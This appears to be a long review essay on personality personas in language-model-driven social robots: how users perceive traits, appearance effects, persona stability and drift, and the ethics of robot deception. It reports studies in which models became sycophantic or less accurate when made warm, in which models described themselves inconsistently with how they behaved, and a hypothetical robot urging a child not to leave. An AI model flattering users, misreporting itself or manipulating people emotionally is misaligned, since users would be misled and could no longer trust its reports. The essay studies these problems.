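Users have some reason to expect certain traits to go together, because they do in people. In the human questionnaire answers in *ActTraitBench* (2026), more extraverted people tended to be less neurotic (a correlation of −0.44) and more conscientious (0.39). Rahman and Desai note that psychologists also describe a broader trait called Stability, which covers what agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability have in common. The same three traits moved together when people read the Hamburg chats, so the readers may have judged the chatbot as they would a person.

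The language model may link traits as well. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) describes a way to change a model's personality by adjusting its internal activity instead of its prompt. For each trait, the researchers found a direction to push that activity. Some of these directions overlapped, such as those for agreeableness and openness, and when the researchers removed the overlap, the method became much less effective.

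A model told only to be disagreeable might therefore become irritable too. A user who called it emotionally unstable would be wrong about the intended persona but right about how the robot tends to behave. Becker and colleagues didn't separately measure how stable the robot's behaviour was, so they can't tell whether users misread it or described it accurately. The safety ratings are harder to defend this way, since sarcasm is poor evidence that a robot is physically dangerous.

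The high recognition rates in M2HRI aren't evidence against spillover, because Hasan and colleagues asked each group of viewers about only one trait. Someone who correctly picked out the neurotic robot might also have thought it unkind or careless, but had no way to report that in the test.

### Expectations set by the body

Users usually see a robot before they hear it speak, so its appearance helps set their expectations of its personality. A manufacturer can change the robot's prompt overnight without changing its appearance, which may suit one persona much better than another.

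A small study in Finland shows how this can happen when a robot's appealing design works against its role. In *Perception of Robot Personality Traits Based on its Design and Behavior*, Marambe, Ahtinen and Chowdhury (2025) had eight master's students take a lesson on social media ethics from QTrobot, a small, childlike humanoid meant to be a teaching assistant. The students wanted it to be friendly, supportive and professional. They found it likeable, but its high-pitched voice made it seem less trustworthy and its childlike looks made it seem less reliable and serious. The robot spoke from a fixed programme, and the sample was too small to show how common this reaction is.

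Gender cues in a robot's body also affect how people judge it, at least when they judge what it can do. In *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, Grassini and Guidi (2026) showed 314 people a picture of either a masculine or a feminine robot. Some participants also read that the robot was independent and decisive (stereotypically masculine traits), others read that it was gentle and helpful (stereotypically feminine traits), and a third group read no description.

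For stereotypically masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or guarding a home, people rated the masculine robot more suitable than the feminine one (4.78 against 4.29 out of 7). The robot's appearance made no reliable difference for tasks such as childcare and preparing meals. People rated a robot as somewhat more human-like when its described personality matched the gender stereotype of its body. With the feminine description, the feminine robot scored 2.48 out of 5 for human-likeness and the masculine robot 2.17. With the masculine description, the masculine robot scored higher by a similar margin, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Matching the personality to the body had no reliable effect on how much people trusted or liked the robot.

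These results are indirect evidence about legibility, because Grassini and Guidi told participants what the robot's personality was and so couldn't measure whether anyone would misread it. The pictures also differed in more than gender. For example, the masculine robot had broad shoulders and the feminine one had pink details. The findings suggest that a gentle persona might seem out of place in a masculine body, but it would take another experiment to show that users then miss the gentleness.

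Other features may set expectations in the same way. *Why That Robot?* (2026) cites research in which people linked dark colours with strength and durability, and light colours in service settings with cleanliness and approachability. It also warns that a more human-like design makes cues such as skin tone more noticeable, leaving the robot more open to stereotyping. In *Bot Appétit!* (2025), an exploratory study, people looked at motionless robots in a virtual-reality kitchen and imagined working with them. How competent they thought a robot was seemed to depend partly on its size. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) lists intelligence, trustworthiness and empathy among the qualities that earlier research had linked to a robot's looks.

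### How users differ

An average rating can hide large disagreements about the same robot. The agreeable NICO averaged 4.70 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.36. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about three in ten people would have rated the robot below the midpoint of 4, on the disagreeable side.

Some of that variation may come from the user's own personality. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, introverted participants rated the introverted on-screen character as more introverted than extraverted participants did. They may have been projecting their own personality onto it, which psychologists call assumed similarity. But introverts also seemed to distinguish the introverted and extraverted characters more sharply, so they may have been more sensitive to the cues. The experiment can't distinguish between these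 explanations. Marambe and colleagues found that QTrobot's role as a teaching assistant shaped students' expectations more than the students' own traits did, though they had only eight students.

In one comparison from Grassini and Guidi's experiment, women rated the feminine robot less intelligent than the masculine one (3.57 against 3.84 out of 5), while men's ratings did not reliably differ. The study included many comparisons, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a robot's design on it.

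The evidence on culture is thin and indirect. One workshop group asked how a designed persona could account for cultural differences. Rahman and Desai mention evidence that expressions of the Big Five are relatively stable across cultures. But a short answer that seems efficient in one country might seem rude in another, and Rahman and Desai's experiment wasn't designed to test this.

Age is a particular concern for companion robots because many are meant for older people. The participants who met NICO were 27 years old on average, and 70% of them were students. M2HRI's viewers ranged from 18 to 77, but Hasan and colleagues didn't compare age groups, and 15 viewers per trait would probably have been too few to do so. None of these results shows whether an 80-year-old would read a robot the same way as a younger person would.

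There seems to be no direct evidence on how neurodivergent users read a robot's personality. One workshop group wrote that "Neurodiversity might affect perception and recognition", which is plausible but conjecture. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) describes research on whether robots can help autistic adults practise social situations, such as handling interruptions at work, and suggests that a robot's simple, predictable manner may make this practice less stressful. This doesn't show whether autistic users would attribute the same traits to the robot as other people do, or judge them more accurately.

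### Moderate traits in ordinary use

The optimists and the sceptics agree that users can read a robot's personality when it is extreme, but disagree about whether an owner could do so with a single robot that is only mildly agreeable or mildly anxious.

The optimists' best argument is that owners spend much longer with a robot than participants in an experiment do. A ten-minute experiment is far too short for anyone to hear the 460 replies in the calculation above, but an owner who hears 30 a day would reach that number in about two weeks. People form impressions of colleagues and neighbours from months of unremarkable conversation, even though few keep count of kind remarks.

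Whether time helps depends on why the user was wrong. If a childlike face gave the user a mistaken first expectation, enough evidence from the robot's behaviour should correct it, because in Bayes' rule a wrong prior matters less as evidence accumulates. More evidence does not correct a wrong likelihood, which is a mistaken belief about what a cue means. A user who thinks sarcasm is a sign of instability will become surer that the robot is unstable with every sarcastic remark. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for spillover and for cues that mean something different in a robot than in a person, and weaker for appearance.

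An experiment could test this directly by having each participant take one robot home for eight weeks. The researchers would set the robot's agreeableness to 2, 3 or 4 on M2HRI's five-point scale and leave the other traits at the neutral 3. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions, they would need about 64 people per version, or 192 in all. They could also put each version in two different bodies to see whether the influence of appearance fades.

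Participants would describe the robot in their own words before seeing any questionnaire. An item such as "critical, quarrelsome" suggests a trait they might never have considered, and M2HRI's viewers knew which trait to look for. Free descriptions can also reveal reactions a rating scale misses. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), people generally liked the polite robots, but some wrote that something was off, mostly because the robots were "too polite". After describing the robot, participants could predict what it would do in a new situation, such as a user rejecting its advice. Accurate predictions would show that reading a robot's personality is useful, which was the optimists' reason for giving it one.

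The researchers would also need to know how each robot had behaved. Separate raters could judge recordings of its conversations without being told which persona it had been assigned. If the owner and the raters described the same personality, but it differed from the one in the system prompt, the model would have failed to play the persona, and the owner would have read the robot correctly.

The version set to 3 would serve as a control, because people's impressions of a robot can change even if the robot stays the same. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* cites studies in which people shared more about themselves with robots over repeated sessions and came to see the robots as more social and competent. Without a control, researchers might conclude that users had become better at reading a robot's personality when they had only grown fonder of it.

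Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Zhang and colleagues gave each participant a single robot, and Rahman and Desai tested a medium persona, but each study relied on one short session. If the optimists are right, owners' descriptions of the robots set to 2 and 4 would differ more over the eight weeks, and their predictions would become more accurate. If the sceptics are right, owners would grow more confident without becoming more accurate, and those who liked their robot would also call it calm, careful and safe.

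## Whether there is a stable personality to read

Arguments over legibility mostly assume that a robot has a personality for users to read. Some researchers doubt this, because they suspect that telling a language model to play a warm or careful character changes little besides how it talks. If they are right, a user who recognises the character still can't predict what the robot will do.

The usual reply is that users only need a robot to behave consistently, not to have traits in the human sense. Dregger and colleagues' definition of artificial personality requires little more than consistent behavior.

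### Six requirements for a personality

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) make the fullest sceptical case in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They review whether language models' answers to Big Five tests meet six characteristics that psychologists use to define human personality traits, and conclude that the models fully meet none of them.

| Characteristic of human traits | Evidence from language models |
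|---|---|
| Internal to the individual | Mixed. Answers often fit together, but may only reproduce patterns in the training text |
| Stable over time | Too little evidence, and some of it conflicts |
| Consistent across situations | Scores shift with the wording of the prompt, the assigned persona and the conversation partner |
| Different between individuals | Most models score alike, in the socially desirable direction |
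| An influence on behaviour | Mixed |
| A useful summary of behaviour | Poor. Items such as "I am the life of the party" don't apply to a model |

Some of these failures matter less for a robot than for a theory of personality. Zierahn and colleagues count changes in a model's scores under a new persona as evidence against consistency, but designers give a robot its character by assigning it a persona. It is more worrying if a robot's behaviour varies while its prompt stays the same. They also concede that personality tests may capture patterns that matter to people working with a model, provided researchers check this instead of assuming it.

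Philosophers disagree along similar lines. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reserves the word "character" for a stable, integrated organisation of emotional dispositions, and argues that fluent emotional behaviour doesn't require one. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) proposes, by contrast, that a model may store stable character profiles, which become actual only when a conversation brings out the relevant dispositions. Both views leave open how regular a robot's behaviour is for someone living with it, and how long it stays that way.

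### What a model's questionnaire answers measure

Much of the evidence for stable model personalities comes from questionnaires. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and relatively stable profiles but doesn't check them against behaviour. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that each model gives characteristic answers across repeated tests, though models are harder to match to their profiles when the language of the test changes.

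A stable profile can come from something other than a trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five test to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The test has items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who tends to agree with everything agrees with both. Let F be the average answer to the items that raise a score and R the average answer to the items that lower it, on a scale from 1 to 5:

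trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

A person who averages 4 on the first set and 2 on the second has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Response bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of those between models. Five models gave the same number for every item. The proprietary models were generally less biased than the open ones but still showed some bias.

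Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Personality Without Persons?*, a larger survey of 244 models, where differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in Big Five scores. Both studies give strong reasons to distrust a claim that one company's model is naturally more agreeable than another's. They are weaker evidence about personas, because they compared different models, while a robot's designer wants to know whether one model behaves differently under two prompts.

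### Describing a trait and acting on it

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model acts as it describes itself. They gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measured risk-taking, a word-association test for social bias, and factual questions used to compare each model's confidence with its accuracy. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with an opposing opinion from a user, and counted it as sycophantic if it switched sides.

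Only about 24% of the links between self-described traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then told the models to be agreeable. The models described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy barely changed. In regressions that used each score to predict whether the persona prompt was in use, an increase of one standard deviation in self-described agreeableness multiplied the odds by about 52 (β = 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (β = 0.03, p = 0.67). The result depended somewhat on wording, since one of the three versions of the persona prompt reliably shifted sycophancy.

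The largest models did better. The links ran in the same direction as in humans 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the results are still relevant to the robot experiments described earlier, several of which used GPT-4o or its smaller version.

The test is also open to the fair objection that Big Five traits are poor predictors of any particular act even in humans, where the correlation rarely exceeds 0.20. Members of the same team addressed this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 11 mostly newer models. Alongside the Big Five, they asked about the specific behaviour they were going to test, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this game. They ran each test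 twice, once with the questions and the task in a single conversation and once in separate ones.

| Behaviour | Stated attitude or intention against behaviour, same conversation | The same, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting against behaviour in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
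| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

All the figures are correlations. The Big Five again predicted almost nothing, with no correlation above 0.07 on the first three tasks. The specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in humans when the model's answers were still in the transcript and could influence what it did next. In a new conversation, only two of the 11 models still behaved reliably in line with their answers. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias very consistently produced more stereotyped associations.

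Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 character descriptions as personas. The personas generally made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but they didn't make behaviour match those self-descriptions in any of the nine models that had failed.

The problem might still be that the questions were borrowed from human psychology. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about things language models actually do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers barely correlated with 151 people's ratings of the models' behaviour (0.09 on average), although those ratings agreed fairly well with ratings by other AI models (0.51). The clearest example is caution, where observers saw consistent differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' descriptions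 of themselves correlated at −0.14 with the observers' ratings.

This result supports the view that regular behaviour is enough. The models differed in ways an observer could detect, although asking them about themselves was a poor way to identify those differences.

### When a persona does change behaviour

Users' ratings give a more favourable picture of personas than the behavioural tasks do. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, each with an extreme setting on one trait, and had 500 people complete a task with one chatbot each. The chatbots' self-ratings correlated with users' ratings at 0.58 for agreeableness and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the other traits. Zou and colleagues treat this as poor agreement, but it isn't so far from the average correlation of 0.36 they cite between people's self-ratings and others' ratings of them. However,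 the extreme settings should have made agreement easier for the chatbots.

The chatbots' task affected how users rated their personality as much as the prompt did. In travel planning, users rated chatbots prompted to be highly conscientious 4.60 out of 5 for conscientiousness, and those prompted to be unconscientious 3.20. When the chatbots offered emotional support, the ratings were 3.93 and 3.97. A designer who tested a conscientious persona on a travel-booking robot could therefore misjudge how it would come across in a care home.

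Some studies have also found that personas affect sycophancy. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 275 personas to 13 small models. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with users' opinions more often, with correlations as high as 0.87. In the largest model, the correlation was negative (−0.48). The conflict with *The Personality Illusion* may come from differences between the tests. Shah and colleagues presented an opinion, asked "Don't you agree?" and used software to look for words of agreement, while Han and colleagues checked whether a model abandoned an answer it had already given. A prompt could easily make a model say agreeable things without making it abandon an answer.

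The best evidence that personality is more than style comes from training, which changes the model itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies rewritten in a warmer tone. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. Three of the models also went through the same training with cold replies, and their accuracy did not consistently decline. Ibrahim and colleagues found signs that prompting a model to be warm can have a similar effect to warmth training.

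So changing a robot's manner can also change its conduct, but not necessarily in a way that users would guess. Few people would infer from a robot's kind voice that it is more likely to be wrong about a medicine. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) reports a related problem, that models prompted with a personality often handled disputes differently from people with the same traits.

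### Reading the persona correctly and predicting wrongly

To predict what a robot will do from its personality, a user has to infer the trait from the cues and then infer the action from the trait:

P(action | cues) = Σ P(action | trait) × P(trait | cues)

The sum is over the possible traits, and the formula assumes that the cues matter only through the trait. Most of the robot experiments tested only the second factor, whether people recognise the trait.

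Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's persona is careful and its owner is 90% sure of this. The owner thinks a careful robot would remember a promised reminder 95% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. The owner therefore puts the chance of a reminder at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 91%. If reminders depend on a scheduling program that works 60% of the time under any persona, the owner is right about the robot's character but badly overestimates the chance of a reminder. More conversation would make the owner surer that the robot is careful and slightly raise the mistaken prediction, which only missed reminders would correct.

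### Drift during a conversation

Even a persona that does shape behaviour may fade as a conversation goes on, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one likely reason, which is that the growing conversation gradually outweighs the original instructions. For example, if each exchange adds 50 words to Botson's short system prompt, the prompt makes up only about a tenth of what the model receives after 20 exchanges. The paper cites Li and co-authors (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes, that result came from LLaMA-2-70B, now a very old model, talking to a copy of itself.

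Newer models also drift, though unevenly. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others drifted after tens of steps, and one barely drifted. Drift also depends on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to their default assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or asking about the AI's own nature.

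People are likely to have those conversations with a companion robot. But both experiments measured movement away from a model's usual assistant character, and neither used a robot. A designer's "cheerful tutor" persona might be more stable than that character, or less.

A model can also take in only a limited amount of text, so software eventually has to cut or summarise a long transcript. In the *ContextEcho* tests, summarising didn't reliably undo the drift. Inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens (word fragments) to remind the model of its role moved every model back towards its usual manner. A robot's software could do something similar every few minutes with little extra computation.

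### Memory, updates and new bodies

Over weeks, the continuity of a robot's personality depends on what the robot stores. The groups in Ashok and colleagues' workshop saw identity over time as mainly a problem of memory, and M2HRI's memory experiment fits that view. Memory can also make a persona drift from its design. Software adds stored conversations to the prompt, so two robots that start with the same persona may behave differently after a year with different families.

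The model can also change. A robot company often rents its language model from another firm, which may update or retire it. In the warmth experiment, most of the retrained models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics but made more mistakes in conversation, so a robot maker that ran only the standard tests could miss such a change. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Any robot that used the updated version could have become more flattering even though its system prompt stayed the same.

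Users might perceive a different personality when a persona moves to another robot body, even if its words stay the same. Botson's gestures and Ameca's facial animations each work on only one body. A company could copy the character description from one robot to the other in seconds, but it would have to rebuild the movements, and users would bring different expectations to the new face.

### When the company closes

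A business decision can end a robot's personality altogether. The Californian company Embodied made Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children aged about five to ten. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing because a funding round had failed, and warned that Moxie would stop working because its conversation depended on remote servers. The company later released software that let owners with some technical skill run Moxie from a computer at home.

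A child could have read Moxie's character perfectly and still had no warning that the robot might stop talking. A person's friendliness is some evidence that they will still be around next month, but the friendliness of a robot that runs on a company's servers reflects what someone wrote in a prompt. The company's finances are a better guide to whether the robot will keep working.

### How to measure stability

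Zierahn and colleagues list three checks for any claimed trait in a language model. Repeated tests should give similar scores, the trait should appear across situations, and the test should measure the same thing in every group researchers compare. The reviews and experiments above suggest a fourth check, that the scores should be based on behaviour.

Existing measures of drift don't always do this. *SPASM* (2026) describes a method that asks a model the same questions about its persona's concerns, emotions and motives at intervals during a conversation. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how far the answer has moved from the first one:

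drift at turn t = cosine distance (answer at turn t, first answer)

This takes little effort and can be automated. But a robot could keep describing its motives the same way while treating its user differently. Kocielnik and colleagues found roughly this with personas.

A better test would put the robot through a fixed set of situations, such as a user rejecting its advice or asking it to keep a secret. Researchers would run the set in a fresh conversation, after an hour of talk, after a month of stored memories, after a model update and in a second body. Raters who didn't know the persona or the condition would score what the robot did. For each trait, the researchers could then calculate:

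stability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within a persona across conditions)

A value near 1 would mean that the ratings depended mostly on the persona, and a value near 0 would mean that they depended mostly on the occasion. Researchers would need to repeat the runs to separate real change from the model's ordinary randomness. They would also need to calculate the figure separately for each kind of change, since a robot might be steady from day to day and still change sharply with an update. Manufacturers could test each update in the same situations before releasing it and warn owners if the robot's behaviour had shifted.

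## Whether a robot's persona deceives its users

A robot can play its persona reliably for years and still give its owner a false idea of what it is. The neurotic restaurant greeter described earlier told people it was grateful for its colleagues' support. The colleagues were fictional, and few researchers would say the robot felt grateful. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether such a statement deceives anyone.

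The argument that it does has four steps:

1. The robot displays a sign of a mental state, such as gratitude.
2. The robot doesn't have that state.
3. The user comes to believe that it does.
4. Someone is answerable for the user's false belief.

Even if all four steps hold, they don't show that the deception is wrong, because it may be harmless or kind, as white lies often are. In a scoping review of 22 studies on the ethics of humanlike conversational agents, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) found that the literature concentrates on risks such as deception, but that little empirical work connects the effects on users to advice for designers.

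### The case for calling it deception

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006, *In the hands of machines?*) object to robots as companions and carers for older people because such robots depend on people mistaking them for something they are not. They consider failing to see the world accurately a minor moral failure in itself. They also argue that people want to be loved and cared for, and that falsely believing that someone loves them doesn't give them that, however happy it makes them. Sparrow (2015, *Robots in aged care*) applies a similar standard to a future in which robots provide all the care for the very old, and calls that future a dystopia. Surveys showing that users are content can't refute this argument, because it doesn't assume that users are unhappy.

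Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, also accept the four steps but argue that deception doesn't require an intention to deceive. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of the inedible monarch, though the butterfly intends nothing. Some people with dementia believe that a baby doll in their care home is a real baby, and will even give up their bed for it, although the manufacturer only meant to make a toy. A robot can also create a false belief that nobody intended. Sharkey and Sharkey also cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who holds that a machine necessarily deceives when it says "I love you", because it lacks the corresponding mental state. Its makers can foresee this deception even if they don't intend it.

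Unlike the Sparrows, Sharkey and Sharkey think deception is wrong only when it does harm. Someone who believes that a robot cares for them may confide in it, follow its bad advice or neglect their friends. Relatives may visit less because the robot seems company enough. People who overestimate what a robot understands may also rely on it for decisions it can't make, such as judging whether a child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke them into a toaster.

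They argue that the most serious harm would be to babies whose parents leave them with robots for long periods. Their evidence for this is indirect, because nobody could ethically run that experiment. They cite children in Romanian orphanages and Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys with artificial mothers made of wire or cloth. But those cases show the effects of missing care, not of deception. A baby left with a robot that didn't simulate affection would presumably suffer just as much.

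Other researchers see a place for some deception. In Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018), the roboticist Ronald Arkin asks whether people have a right to honesty from robots. He suggests that deceiving someone could still be valuable if it calmed them during a rescue or helped manage dementia.

### Whether the robot lacks the feeling

Most critics take the second step for granted. The sociologist Sherry Turkle wrote that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, quotes that line and disputes it, after separating three things that a robot's false signal can be about:

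- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. The greeter's fictional colleagues are an example.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, such as gratitude.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or state that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

Danaher argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. The argument rests on "ethical behaviourism", the claim that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another being feels. People can't look into a partner's mind, so they judge whether their partner's love is genuine by how the partner acts. Danaher would apply the same standard to robots, and doesn't think being made of plastic or lacking a brain should override it. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but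 behave much like everyone else, and nobody treats their feelings as fake.

This doesn't mean users should believe every display. Danaher requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and a robot that professes affection while acting against its user's interests may be a false friend.

The argument is weaker for a robot that speaks through a language model. By Bayes' rule, behaviour is evidence of a feeling only if it would be less likely without the feeling. A model will produce grateful or sullen sentences depending on the character its prompt describes, so someone who knows this learns very little about the robot's feelings from its words. Such a robot may also fail Danaher's consistency test, since the models in *The Personality Illusion* called themselves agreeable without behaving much more agreeably.

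### Whether users believe it

Someone who enjoys a robot's affection as fiction holds no false belief. Sorell and Draper would call a robot deceptive only if its makers intentionally led people to think it was a real human or animal, a view Sharkey and Sharkey dispute. By that standard, Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people, is not deceptive, because it can comfort them without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. The standard seems too narrow for a robot that talks, because its owner can know it is a machine and still wrongly believe that it worries about them.

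Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, classifies deception by its effect on the user. Deception is full when someone thinks a robot is a human, an animal or anything else other than a machine, and partial when they know it is a machine but can't help reacting as if it were alive.

Damiano and Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, start from similar psychology but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that people react to a robot's emotional cues immediately, without first working out what is in its mind, so the reaction doesn't depend on a false belief. Both sides could therefore agree about how users react and still disagree about whether to call it deception. Sætra exempts plays and games, where people expect pretence, so whether a home robot deceives its owners depends largely on whether they expect pretence from it.

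People can also attribute a mind to a robot that displays no feelings. In an exploratory experiment reported in *Are social robots inherently deceptive?*, Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues (2026) found that people easily attributed mental states to a robot that was neither humanoid nor social, with no story to encourage them. The researchers propose that deception is a mismatch between the ordinary and the scientific understanding of a robot. By that definition, a robot could deceive people without taking the first of the four steps.

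Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares robots to stage magic. The software designer Bruce Tognazzini had argued in 1993 that interface designers may create illusions as magicians do, provided they are honest about it outside the performance. Coeckelbergh argues that designers, users and machines create the performance together, and rejects the division into a real machine and an illusory character. Coeckelbergh finds it more useful to ask whether the performance is good for the people involved. A performance of friendship might be fine for an adult but bad for a young child. Coeckelbergh accepts that claiming the machine really has emotions is a problem.

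The media scholar Simone Natale also treats some deception as an ordinary feature of media. According to Babel and colleagues, Umbrello and Natale place socially interactive AI on a continuum from "banal" to "strong" deception, depending on how much it misleads people about its nature.

Sharkey and Sharkey reply that the comparison with magic works best for an audience that knows something about robots, and less well for young children or people with dementia. Unlike a magic show, a companion robot's performance also continues all day, and the robot follows a system prompt that its owner normally can't read.

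### Who is answerable

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi argue in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of research on human-robot interaction (HRI), that a robot can't technically deceive anyone. They see it as only an instrument of deception, so they hold its developers responsible. They draw on Sætra, who compares robots to advanced costumes that a designer wears to a masquerade. Sætra adds that distributors and the owners who deploy a robot may also be responsible. Responsibility remains even if nobody can predict what the robot will do, because someone chose to build it that way.

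Nobody writes a language model's sentences in advance, so a robot may say something its maker did not intend. Suppose a robot tells a child that it will be lonely if she leaves. If the system prompt included an instruction to discourage goodbyes, the maker intended something close to that sentence. If it only specified a friendly manner, the maker may not have intended the sentence but could still have foreseen it, which is enough for deception according to Matthias and to Sharkey and Sharkey. Marketers can also contribute to the false belief. Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of Cozmo, a small robot advertised as having "real emotions".

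Coeckelbergh says users share responsibility because they help create the performance, but he insists that machines can't bear any. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that people have much choice about anthropomorphising a needy-looking robot, and it would be harsh to blame someone with dementia for doing so. Rosero (2024) found that ordinary people attribute hidden state deception more to a robot's designers than to the robot.

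Who benefits from the deception also matters. Shim and Arkin's taxonomy, as Esposito and colleagues describe it, classifies robot deception by whether the target is human, whether the deception serves the deceiver or someone else, and whether it works through the robot's body or its behaviour. These three distinctions give eight types. A robot that pretends to be upset so that a patient will take a medicine uses behaviour to deceive a human for that human's benefit.

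Commercial robots are harder to classify, because the same plea may protect both a patient's health and a company's subscription income. The user needs to know whose motives are behind the robot's signals. Danaher calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for another man to send.

Everyone in the table below accepts that robots display signs of mental states. They differ about the other three steps.

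| Position | The robot lacks the state | The user believes in it | Someone is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and Sparrow | Accept | Accept | Makers, though users also fail to see the world accurately |
| Matthias | Accepts | Accepts that makers can foresee it | Makers |
| Sharkey and Sharkey | Accept | Accept, especially for vulnerable users | Mainly developers and sellers |
| Sorell and Draper | Don't dispute | Deny that users usually mistake a robot for a living thing | Only someone who intended the false belief |
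| Danaher | Denies that anyone can assume this if the behaviour is complete and consistent | Accepts, but thinks the belief may be justified | Whoever's goals the signal serves |
| Sætra | Accepts | Counts subconscious reactions too | Always a human |
| Coeckelbergh | Rejects the contrast between real and illusory states | Says users help create the experience | Designers and users |

### Betrayal and the loss of trust

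Danaher is most concerned about hidden state deception. Following the philosopher Avishai Margalit, Danaher distinguishes thin relations, such as a sale, from thick ones, such as friendship, in which people owe each other loyalty. A companion robot that shares someone's daily life can create a thick relation. If a company uses the robot's friendly manner to hide recording, Danaher calls it a betrayal, worse than the same surveillance by an ordinary device.

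The charge of betrayal makes sense only if the friendship was real, so it depends on ethical behaviourism. Someone who rejects that theory could still ask for similar protection. Danaher suggests treating some robots, or the companies behind them, like lawyers, who owe their clients loyalty without being their friends.

Sætra objects that superficial and hidden state deception can't be neatly separated. A robot that fakes empathy also conceals its lack of empathy, and one that strokes its chin before answering conceals how quickly it can reason. The first example isn't convincing, because Danaher defined hidden state deception as concealing something the robot has, and a lack of empathy is the absence of a capacity. The second example fits both definitions.

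Sætra's larger worry is that people who discover a robot has misled them may be less trusting next time, and that this distrust could spread to their dealings with other people. Even white lies do harm on this view, because someone who always praises a partner's outfit is no longer useful as a judge of outfits. Sætra says the long-term effects need more research, and they are far from certain. For example, a person might learn to discount a robot's compliments but still trust a friend's.

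### Four levels of anthropomorphic deception

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani want designers to decide how much pretence a particular robot needs, instead of making every robot as humanlike as possible. Their framework has four levels, based on what the robot claims about itself. A robot claims humanlikeness through features such as a face or human speech. It claims agency when it presents itself as acting on its own goals, and selfhood when it presents itself as a lasting individual with feelings or desires. The claims build on one another, so a robot that claims selfhood also claims the other two.

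The reminders in this table are invented, but the levels and acceptable uses come from the framework.

| Level | What the robot claims | A reminder to take medicine | Acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing humanlike | A chime sounds and a compartment of the pillbox lights up. | Machines such as vacuum cleaners and delivery robots |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness | "It's eight o'clock, time for your tablet. I'm only a robot, and your nurse set this reminder." | Most applications |
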